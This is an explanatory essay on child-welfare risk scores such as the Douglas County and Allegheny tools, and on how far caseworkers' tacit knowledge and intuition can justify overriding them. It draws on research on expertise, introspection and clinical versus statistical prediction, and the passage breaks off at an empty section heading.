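# Tacit knowledge and professional intuition as grounds for disputing algorithmic risk scores

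## What a risk score says and on what grounds a professional may doubt it

A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a person is to have a stated bad outcome within a stated time. Hospitals use such scores to forecast readmission, parole boards to forecast new offences, and child-protection agencies to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score usually goes to a professional who makes the final decision and sometimes believes the score is wrong for that person. Some professionals can explain why, but others have only a conviction, and psychologists, doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much weight such a conviction deserves.

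In Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy suburb of Denver, small teams of caseworkers meet in the morning to review the previous day's reports. One report alleged that a boy's carers were neglecting his physical needs and not supervising him. It scored 19 out of 20, but the team closed it without an investigation. One caseworker argued that the score was too high because it missed the nuances of parenting: nobody had said that the boy was malnourished from lack of food, he got soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and he had eventually made it home from school. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) takes this exchange from transcripts of recorded meetings. The transcripts end at the decision, so they don't show whether the team's judgment or the score was more accurate.

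In May 2026 the US government offered $6 million for pilots of predictive models in child welfare (Administration for Children and Families, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation won the grants (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026), and some of them will use the models to sort hotline calls, according to the trade outlet StateScoop. There is some reason to expect benefits. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in which supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. Services and foster placements rose for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment reports fell.

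### How a score comes about

The Douglas County tool is fairly typical. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it. They began with 221,519 records of past referrals (reports of suspected maltreatment) from the Denver area and a neighbouring county, with one record for each child on each referral. For every record, they had facts from government databases and knew what later happened to the child.

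The facts the tool uses are its 460 predictors. Of these, 218 concern the family's use of public benefits, 155 its history with child welfare and juvenile justice, 51 age and gender, and 10 open cases. The remaining 26 describe how many victims, other children and alleged perpetrators the current referral involves, but not what the caller alleged.

A statistical procedure then gives each predictor a weight. In logistic regression, the method behind this tool, the predicted probability of the outcome is

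p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀.

Each x is a fact about the family, and each b is the weight given to that fact. The builders used a variant called lasso, which caps the total size of the weights and so makes many of them exactly zero. A more elaborate method ranked cases better in their tests, but they kept lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

To produce the score a caseworker sees, the builders sorted the predicted probabilities into twenty equal groups, using data for the whole Denver region, so a 20 marks the riskiest 5% of the region's referrals. The score is a rank, and a referral can rank high even when its predicted probability is modest. A referral with several children gets the highest score among them, so a worker who finds a 19 absurd for one child may be looking at a sibling's score.

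All of this depends on the outcome the builders chose to predict, which was removal from home within 24 months. They call removal a "proxy" for a broader set of harms. Agencies choose proxies because maltreatment mostly goes unobserved, whereas removals are recorded. The drawback is that removal is a decision made by an agency and a court. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a report on a similar tool in the county around Pittsburgh, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) acknowledge the worry that such a model may predict the system's response to a family rather than the danger to the child.

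Both teams checked their scores against other records. In the Denver data, children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later case involving a death or near-death. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4, though the numbers were small, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 3.9. So the proxy does track serious harm, but perhaps less well for some children than for others.

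Some agencies add a threshold, a score above or below which policy recommends a particular decision. Douglas County has none, and it told staff in training that they could close high-scoring referrals and investigate low-scoring ones. Under Allegheny County's 2019 rules, a score above 17 on a referral with a child of 16 or younger set the software's default to "investigate", and a supervisor who disagreed had to record a written justification. About 24 per cent of referrals fell under this rule. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes later rules under which the default is to close the case if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven.

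An override is a decision that departs from what the score or its threshold recommends. In an upward override, the professional treats the case as riskier than the score indicates, and in a downward override, as safer. The Douglas County team made a downward override when it closed a referral scored 19. In Allegheny, supervisors handling the highest scores must give a written justification for departing from the default, but not for accepting it.

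### The 35 children and the 65

Calibration and discrimination both matter in judging a risk score. Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies, so about 35 in 100 cases scored at 35 per cent should have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases that will have the outcome above those that will not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which for removals is the chance that a randomly chosen referral that ended in removal has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of about 76 per cent for the second version of the Allegheny tool, where 50 per cent would be no better than chance. They also concede that the figure for their first version was too high, because siblings had been split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

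A model can be well calibrated without ranking children accurately by risk, and vice versa. If an agency assigned every child the regional average, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish one child from another. If it halved every probability from a good model, the ranking would stay the same but the forecasts would no longer be calibrated.

In Douglas County, at the time of the recordings, children with scores below 9 had a less than 5 per cent chance of being removed from home within 24 months, and children with a score of 20, the highest possible, had a 35 per cent chance. If the tool is well calibrated, about 65 of every 100 children who score 20 are not removed in that time.

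A caseworker who predicts that one of these children will be all right is therefore more likely right than wrong, and being right is not evidence against the tool. It does not show skill either, because someone who predicted the same for all 100 children would be right about 65 and miss the other 35. To show skill, the caseworker would have to distinguish the 65 from the 35, which is harder.

Suppose, for illustration, that the caseworker picks out 40 of the 100 as safe. If the picks are no better than chance, about 14 of the 40 will leave home, which is the same 35 per cent. If only 6 do, the caseworker has found something that the score missed, because the risk is 15 per cent among the chosen 40 and about 48 per cent among the other 60. The total is still 35 in 100, so the score is calibrated in both cases. Calibration therefore does not rule out that someone with better information could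 improve on the score, but it is not evidence that anyone can.

Of 100 children at the bottom of the scale, with scores below 9, fewer than 5 are removed from home. A worker who predicts removal for one of these children, however worried, is probably wrong unless something sets that child apart from the others.

Records from before the Douglas County tool existed give a weak hint of how this works in practice. When the tool's builders scored those old referrals, they found that staff had closed the referrals of more than 40 per cent of the children with a score of 20. Of those children, 27 per cent were referred again and went into care within two years. That is lower than 35 per cent, but it doesn't show that staff picked the safer children, because closing a referral also takes away an occasion for removal and could produce the gap without any skill.

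A 35 per cent chance of removal may be ample reason to investigate, even though the child will most likely stay at home. A caseworker who correctly judges removal unlikely can therefore still be wrong not to investigate.

### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest reason to doubt a score is private information, meaning facts that the professional has and the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) describes how call workers in Allegheny County hear the allegation itself, while the score summarises administrative records that no one could read in the time available. The county meant the two to complement each other. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) reports a related gap in an older instrument adopted by over 30 US states, whose scores did not match what caseworkers had written about family risk in their own notes. This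 mismatch shows that the coded data had left something out, though not whether the scores or the notes were right.

Private information can also include knowledge of gaps in the records. The Douglas County system linked a person to past files only if name, social security number and date of birth all matched, so a missing birth date could leave the model with an incomplete history. A worker who knows the family may notice the gap. Private information stops being private once a model includes it. The first Allegheny model ignored the allegations, but the second included them as predictors, so staff could no longer claim that the model lacked them.

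A professional may also doubt a score because of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. It often appears as an intuition, a quick judgement reached without conscious steps the person could report, but an intuition can also have little basis. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers followed the score less closely than less experienced colleagues did, and were far more likely to order an investigation at the same score. This pattern would be expected if years on the job build up knowledge that the model lacks, but also if senior workers formed their habits before the tool arrived.

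Sometimes a professional accepts the forecast but has a different question or goal. The model predicts removal within two years, while a caseworker may be asking whether the child is safe tonight, whether the allegation meets the legal standard, or whether a second investigation would add nothing because a social worker already visits the family. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that people may weigh things besides accuracy, such as equity. A worker with a different goal can accept the 35 per cent and still close the case, though in conversation they can easily end up saying "the score is too high".

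The remaining source is error or prejudice. A recent tragedy can distort how a worker judges later calls, and so can a family's race or poverty. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that before it had the tool, its staff investigated Black children at higher rates than white children, especially among those at higher risk. It cites an estimate that the tool cut the gap for the highest-risk referrals from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county is defending its own tool, however, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) relates an earlier finding that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The two findings are compatible, because the first compares staff decisions with and without the tool, while the second compares the tool's recommendations with the decisions staff made after seeing them. Together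 they show that a worker's disagreement with a score can't be assumed to come from prejudice.

A person who has an intuition can find it very hard to tell these sources apart. Thea Snow, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, makes a related point through an invented London social worker named Molly in *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on the UK government's Supporting Families blog. In one story, a child has missed a week of school and the tool rates the risk as low. Molly rings the mother, who is wildly erratic on the phone. Molly can recall only a few parents in her 20 years of work who seemed so unstable, so she suspects an acute psychosis and escalates the case. In another story, a neighbour reports shouting, slammed doors and a crying child, and the tool again rates the risk as low. Molly heard that morning about a child who died after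 similar reports came to nothing, and she sends the case for a face-to-face assessment.

Snow counts the first decision as expertise and the second as bias. Yet in both, Molly overrides a low score upward, and she could easily feel equally sure each time. She would experience her memory of the dead child as alarm about the current one. The case is invented, so it proves nothing about real social workers, but it shows why sincerity and strength of feeling are poor guides to where a doubt came from.

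The case of the boy with the small pieces of soap is no easier to classify. The caseworker cited facts from the report, which looks like private information. But the same remarks could express a view about how bad neglect must be before the state steps in, which would be a difference of goal. They could also come from long experience with households that look worse than they are. Or the team may have made up its mind before it opened the score, as the county's procedure required, and then found reasons to keep its decision.

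Only private information gives the worker a ready reason to enter on the override form, because it is a fact. Tacit knowledge is by definition hard to put into words. A worker with a different goal can give a reason, but it will concern aims rather than the risk the form is about, and the worker may not have noticed the switch. A worker influenced by prejudice or a vivid memory will seldom give that as the reason and may sincerely offer another. An agency that accepts only overrides with stated reasons will therefore reject some sound judgements along with the bad ones, and will accept some bad ones because the stated reasons are plausible.

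Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on three things. The first is why the reasons are missing, and whether their absence is a normal feature of skill or a warning sign. The second is how accurate judgements without reasons are compared with the score and with chance. The third is how well they hold up when the professional must defend them against a documented score to a supervisor, a court or a grieving family.

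## Why experts often cannot say what they have noticed

Philosophers and psychologists have argued that people who do something well often rely on more than they can report. If so, a caseworker who distrusts a risk score may have a reason she can't state, and this inability is an ordinary by-product of skill. Theories differ on why this happens and on whether patient questioning could bring out the missing reasons. Experiments have also found that the reasons people do give are often wrong.

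### From clues to a whole

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a quite mistaken one, of how he stays upright. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi had worked out the rule that cyclists follow. A rider who starts to tip over steers towards the side he is falling to, and the curve brings him upright again. In modern notation, the radius of the curve that balances a lean of angle θ is

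r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve only a quarter as tight. Few cyclists know this, and a beginner who memorised the formula would still fall off.

Polanyi's explanation is that people are aware of things in two ways. They have focal awareness of whatever they are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on while attending to it. A blind man using a stick for the first time feels it jerk against his hand. With practice, he attends instead to the kerb at the far end, though he still relies on the jerks to feel it. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi calls the clues the "proximal term" of tacit knowing and the thing attended to the "distal term".

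He thought that people recognise faces in the same way. Almost any description of a friend would fit millions of strangers, yet most people could pick the friend out at a glance. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. He thought medical students learn diseases much as people learn faces. Textbooks list the symptoms, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

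Focusing on a clue stops it from working as a clue, just as the word "table" loses its meaning for anyone who repeats it twenty times while listening to the sound. This makes it harder for professionals to justify an override. If a nurse tells a doctor that a baby's colour was slightly off, or a caseworker mentions small pieces of soap, that detail may sound trivial without the other clues that gave it meaning.

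Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be partly uncovered. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and trainers can use them, although the pupil must still discover how to combine them. He also thought that subsidiary awareness could be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his body but can't state the principles that keep him balanced. By contrast, people in one experiment learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

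Polanyi found support in laboratory research on what psychologists then called subception. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, yet they misidentified the syllables when asked. This is weaker evidence than Polanyi took it to be, since a person who names the wrong syllable may still have consciously seen part of the right one.

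Polanyi's theory fits mistaken recognition as well as correct recognition. A witness who confidently picks the wrong man at an identification parade has also attended from features to a face. The theory explains how someone could know a thing without being able to put it into words, but not how a listener could find out whether that person knows it.

### Skill without recited rules

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar position by logic alone. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he attacks the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first consider some truth or rule and then carry it out. According to this doctrine, a caseworker who handles a difficult phone call well does so because she first considered a suitable rule. But people can also consider rules well or badly, and she might have chosen one that didn't fit. To choose intelligently, she would have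 had to consider a second rule about which rules to use. To consider that one intelligently, she would have needed a third, and so on, so she could never begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

"Knowing How and Knowing That", by Gilbert Ryle, describes a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see when a maxim applies. Ryle also describes a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a further premise, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that as well but still can't see that the conclusion follows, because he lacks an ability that no extra statement will supply.

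Defenders of the doctrine can reply that skilled people know the rules "implicitly". Ryle calls this a shuffle, because someone might have all that implicit knowledge and still act like a fool. Stanley and Williamson later argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about a way of doing it. They also argued that a person can act on a truth without separately considering it, which would prevent the regress from starting.

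The dispute is partly about which views Ryle was attacking. Bengson and Moffett think he was also attacking the view that inner states of grasping propositions make an action intelligent, even when no act of thinking occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends him against them, arguing that Ryle's opponents can't bring in such states without assuming what they need to prove.

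This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone judging an override, because both sides accept that a person can act skilfully without first reciting reasons. Ryle also concedes that when a person knows how to do something, it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for what that person does. He holds that people display know-how in what they do. A caseworker can therefore be skilled at judging danger to children without producing a rule, but she does need to judge it well, and her record is the evidence of whether she does.

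### Recognition and the stages of skill

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who also wrote some of the first computer models of human thinking, argues in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagines a gourmet cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers at once and adds that she has no system and just uses her intuition. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation has given her access to information in her memory, and that information contains the answer.

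People have no conscious access to the process of recognition. When they recognise a friend, they know they have done so and can recall a great deal about the friend, but they don't know which features they relied on. Nor can they describe those features well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. An expert who can't explain an intuition has recognised a situation in the same way.

Simon models the process as a set of "productions", rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production brings to mind a diagnosis or a further test. The diagnosis then triggers another production, which brings to mind the outlook and treatments. An expert's memory therefore works like an encyclopedia with a very good index. Analysis still helps somewhat. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once relies almost wholly on recognition,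 and plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where there is time to calculate.

Recognition can be mistaken. Its accuracy depends on what the person has stored in memory, and therefore on whether their work has regular patterns and whether they learn of their mistakes quickly.

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes how people come to act without rules. Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, were both at Berkeley. They wrote the paper for the US Air Force, and pilots are among their main examples.

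A novice pilot reads the instruments and follows rules that require no experience. A competent pilot has learned from examples to recognise conditions such as "verging on stall" and knows guidelines for correcting them, but treats all these conditions as equally important. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in light of a goal. On a landing approach, this pilot notices the plane's position and angle and stops noticing the ground beyond the far end of the runway, but still uses a maxim to decide what to do. An expert has met so many situations that each one directly brings to mind a suitable response. Pilots at this stage report that they no longer feel they are flying an airplane, only that they are flying. In the last stage, mastery, experts sometimes become so absorbed that they stop monitoring their own performance. An expert pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing tends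 to fly worse.

In this model, being unable to explain a judgement is almost a mark of expertise, because the expert no longer uses the rules a novice could recite. The evidence for the model is thin, however. The brothers drew on pilot interviews, training manuals, one man's account of learning to improvise jazz and an earlier study of chess players. They defended this choice by arguing that laboratories distort skilled behaviour, and cited research on judges setting bail and passing sentence. In the laboratory the judges followed the published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This supports the brothers' doubts about laboratories, but it is equally a reason to doubt professionals' accounts of themselves, on which the model depends.

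They also cite a reasoning experiment in which researchers asked 24 people to test a rule by choosing which cards or envelopes to turn over. When the rule concerned stamps on sealed letters, 22 chose correctly, but only 7 did when it concerned arbitrary symbols. Familiar content clearly helped, but the subjects were not experts, and the result doesn't show that experts do without rules.

Simon and the Dreyfus brothers agree that experts act quickly and can't fully explain themselves, but they disagree about why. Simon thinks experts rely on a large store of cues and responses, which a programmer could in principle write down. The Dreyfus brothers think it more plausible that the brain stores whole situations and compares new ones with them, without breaking either into features, though they concede that they can't rule out stored rules. If Simon is right, a risk model could one day include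 whatever a good caseworker responds to, but if the brothers are right, a list of coded predictors will always leave something out. Even then, the model could be more accurate than the caseworker, because what it omits may matter less than the caseworker's mistakes.

### What nobody has said and what nobody can say

Theories of tacit knowledge tend to run together several reasons for silence. The sociologist Harry Collins began to separate them after years of studying how scientists learned from one another to build a new kind of laser. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes three kinds:

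- Relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things that the body can do but its owner can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins explains that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, but more often an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to know and so doesn't mention it. He thinks that both relational and somatic (bodily) knowledge could in principle become explicit, the second through science, but that collective knowledge could not, as far as anyone can now foresee. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf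 may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes someone who shares the customers' way of life.

A single override can involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A hotline worker may know that one school reports every missed lunch while another reports only emergencies, and may never have said so because nobody asked. That knowledge is relational, and once someone asks, it is just private information. A nurse's sense that a baby's belly is too firm under her hand is somatic. A caseworker's sense of what counts as tolerable parenting in a particular town is largely collective, and the argument over the boy with the soap may have depended on it.

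Collins observes that the different kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them and usually occur together. A professional who sincerely says "I can't explain it" may therefore be mistaken. An agency has good reason to ask more questions before it accepts that a judgement can't be put into words. But the answers are useful only if people can report what influenced their judgement.

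### Reasons that people make up

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

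In another study, researchers asked people to memorise pairs of words, some chosen to prompt a particular answer later. They expected people who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent, averaged over eight such pairs. When people were asked why they had named Tide, they said it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

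Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many then solved the problem by making a pendulum of one cord, usually within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had found the solution, most did not mention his hint. One subject, a psychology professor, described a mental image of monkeys swinging through trees.

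The two psychologists concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often rely on a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way, rather than on introspection. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants gave.

Critics have narrowed this claim without overturning it. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that the researchers had asked people about an effect that shows only when groups are compared. No single shopper could see that shoppers in general favour the right-hand pair. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the timing and form of the question matter. People who think aloud while they work can report what they are attending to fairly well, but they do much worse when asked later why they did something,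 which is what an override form requires. The subjects in these experiments were also shoppers and students doing unfamiliar things, so the results don't show directly how well a nurse with twenty years' experience can explain her judgements.

Putting an impression into words may also harm it. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second film of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes of other work, one group spent five minutes describing the robber's face while the other did something unrelated. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Of those who had described him, 38 per cent succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

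Many smaller studies later found weaker effects, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment to a plan they had published in advance (Alogna and colleagues, 2014). In 31 laboratories, describing the robber straight after the film lowered correct identification by only 4 percentage points. In 22 laboratories, people described him after a 20-minute delay, as in the experiment above, and the drop was 16 points. The effect is real, but smaller than it first appeared and very sensitive to timing. The robber was in every set of photographs, but people could say he was not, so some of the drop could come from greater caution rather than worse memory. Recognising a face is also very different from assessing a family. The finding fits Polanyi's view that attention to the parts can disrupt our grasp of the whole, but it doesn't establish that writing a justification makes a risk judgement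 worse.

### Stated and actual weights

Another group of studies comes closer to the situation of a professional facing a score. Researchers give an expert a series of cases, each described by the same few facts (the cues), and ask for a judgement on each. They then use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements:

J = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₖcₖ + e.

Here J is the expert's judgement, each c is a cue, each b is the weight the expert appears to give that cue, and e is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The Douglas County team built its score in much the same way, but this equation predicts the expert's judgement rather than the outcome. The researchers then ask the expert to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and compare the points with the weights.

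In *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early work and found that a handful of cues usually accounted for most of a person's judgements. People overstated the importance of minor cues and understated how far they relied on the main ones. Among the thirteen stockbrokers studied by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), those who had been longest in the business tended to be the least accurate about how much weight they gave each cue. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) found that British general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs claimed to consider more facts about the patient than their decisions reflected.

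Some of the gap may come from the method. When two cues usually occur together, regression can't reliably separate their effects on the expert's judgment. "Importance" is also ambiguous, since a doctor may think a symptom vital and always check for it, though it seldom changes the decision. And, as Simon would expect, people may recognise their own weights even when they are poor at expressing them in points. Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed students a set of weightings that regression had produced for different people, and a surprising number could pick out their own.

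Tacit knowledge is usually described as experts using more cues than they can name, but in these results they named more cues than they used. The design makes it almost impossible to find experts using cues they can't name, because the researchers choose the cues in advance. If a doctor in a real consultation responds to a patient's grey skin, but the written case doesn't mention it, a regression can't detect its effect. Looking for unlisted cues requires a different method.

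### Interviews that bring out hidden cues

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed such a method while studying fire commanders for the US Army. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986) reports interviews with 26 commanders who had on average 23 years' experience, and identifies 156 decision points in 32 incidents. At about four out of five of those decision points, the commander recognised the type of situation and knew what to do without comparing options.

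In one of his best-known cases, from *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, and it roared back. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He put his decision down to extrasensory perception, but questioning brought out a different account. The living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, the fire had been too quiet for that much heat, and it hadn't responded to water as it should. The floor had muffled the noise of the flames below.

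The method that grew out of this work is the critical decision method. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a page on his website, describes it as a retrospective interview about real, non-routine events that required expert decisions. It extends an older practice of collecting accounts of critical incidents, and Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, combined it with memory tasks and the analysis of what people say as they think. An interview usually goes like this:

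1. The interviewer asks for one incident that the expert handled personally and in which experience made a difference. General questions about how the expert works tend to produce textbook answers.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, without interruption.
3. The interviewer tells it back, and together they correct it and arrange the events on a timeline. They mark each point at which the expert's understanding changed or the expert could have acted differently.
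4. They return to each of these points in detail. The interviewer asks what the expert was seeing, hearing and smelling, what the expert expected to happen next, and whether the situation recalled an earlier one.
5. The interviewer changes the story. What if the water had worked at first? What would a beginner have missed, or done instead?

These questions are mostly about what was there and what the expert noticed, rather than why, because people can report observations more reliably than causes. The questions about beginners are aimed especially at relational knowledge, because they prompt the expert to mention things that had seemed too obvious to say.

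Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, where an infection can kill a premature baby within hours. The nurses could often tell that a baby was becoming infected before the test results came back. When asked how they knew, they spoke of intuition or experience. When the interviewers took them through particular cases, they described specific signs, such as changes in colour, alertness and feeding. More than a third of these signs did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

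Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied similar methods to necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns, and again drew out knowledge that current nursing texts lacked. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, which brings together nursing studies of this kind, explains why single questions often fail. Nurses follow patterns of early, faint and ambiguous cues over time, rather than relying on one cue, and keep comparing a patient's present state with the previous one. A nurse asked to name the sign that worried her may have no good answer, because she was responding to a change across several signs. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* draws on interviews with thirty experienced firefighters in Britain and Nigeria, which produced 41 cues, ranging from signs of danger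 to the emotional state of people at the scene.

These interviews are the best evidence that "I just knew" can stand for something definite. They show that experts can often explain more than they first volunteer, and that much of the knowledge that seems impossible to put into words is what Collins would call relational. They are weaker evidence that the recovered cues caused the original judgement. By the time anyone interviewed the lieutenant, he knew the fire had been in the basement, and that knowledge could easily have led him to remember the room as strangely hot and quiet. Maier's professor similarly attributed his solution to an image of monkeys rather than to the hint that had probably prompted it. Interviewers also ask for incidents in which expertise made a difference, so they hear mostly about successes. An officer who had the same feeling but pulled his crew out of a safe building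 would seldom mention it.

A sign that textbooks omit still has to be tested before anyone can call it valid. Someone has to record the sign before the outcome is known and count how often the predicted outcome follows. If the sign proves predictive, an agency may be able to add it to its model, as Allegheny County did with callers' allegations.

### What an unexplained judgement is evidence of

Defenders of professional judgement sometimes treat a lack of reasons as a sign of deep expertise, and its critics treat it as a sign of guesswork. A likelihood ratio can test both ideas. It states how many times more common a sign is among cases of one kind than among cases of another. Let the sign be that a worker can't explain an override, and let the two kinds be overrides that rest on tacit skill and overrides that rest on a groundless hunch. Then

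odds of skill after noticing the silence = odds of skill before × likelihood ratio.

Overrides based on skill and those based on groundless hunches should both often come without reasons, because workers can't access the cues behind skilled recognition and a groundless hunch has no cues behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 overrides rest on skill and 60 on hunches, and that workers can't explain 80 per cent of either kind. Then 32 of the skilled overrides and 48 of the hunches are unexplained, so skill accounts for 40 per cent of the unexplained overrides, the same share as among all 100. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the lack of an explanation doesn't help a supervisor judge whether an override rests on skill.

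The two rates may differ. If people with hunches readily invent reasons, so that only half of their overrides go unexplained, the numbers become 32 and 30, and a missing explanation is weak evidence for the worker's judgement. If instead skilled workers can explain half of their overrides and people with hunches only a fifth of theirs, the numbers are 20 and 48, and a missing explanation is evidence against the worker's judgement. Nisbett and Wilson's results make the first case conceivable, and the interviews with nurses do the same for the second. None of these studies measured the two rates among professionals overriding a score, so a supervisor has no basis for treating a missing explanation as evidence either way.

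A reason is not better evidence just because it is stated fluently. The shoppers easily explained their choice among identical stockings. But a stated reason can give others something to check. If a caseworker says that the boy ate at school every day, someone can ring the school. If the school confirms this, the fact bears on the risk whether or not it prompted her judgement. The only way to check unexplained judgements is to compare them with outcomes over enough cases to tell skill from luck.

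## Comparisons of expert and statistical prediction

Psychologists have checked professional judgements against outcomes for almost a century, usually comparing them with a formula's predictions. An expert prediction is one that a professional makes in their head, whereas a statistical prediction comes from applying a fixed rule or model to coded data. Older writers call expert prediction "clinical" and statistical prediction "actuarial" or "mechanical", even when the subject is parole or university grades. In the standard design, the expert and the formula predict the same outcome for the same people, and researchers see which was right more often.

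The earliest comparison of expert and statistical prediction known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) is a parole study from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons, using 21 facts about each, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences. His formula counted how many of the facts were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

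Later researchers often gave the experts more information than the formula. In a study by Theodore Sarbin (1943), college counsellors forecast first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a file of test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. It predicted women's grades about as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's grades more accurately.

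Wittman (1941) compared hospital psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock. Across 343 patients, the scale was correct about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent. Many of the items were psychiatric impressions, some quite vague. Adding up these impressions by rule predicted improvement much more accurately than discussing the patient at a conference.

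### What the reviews counted

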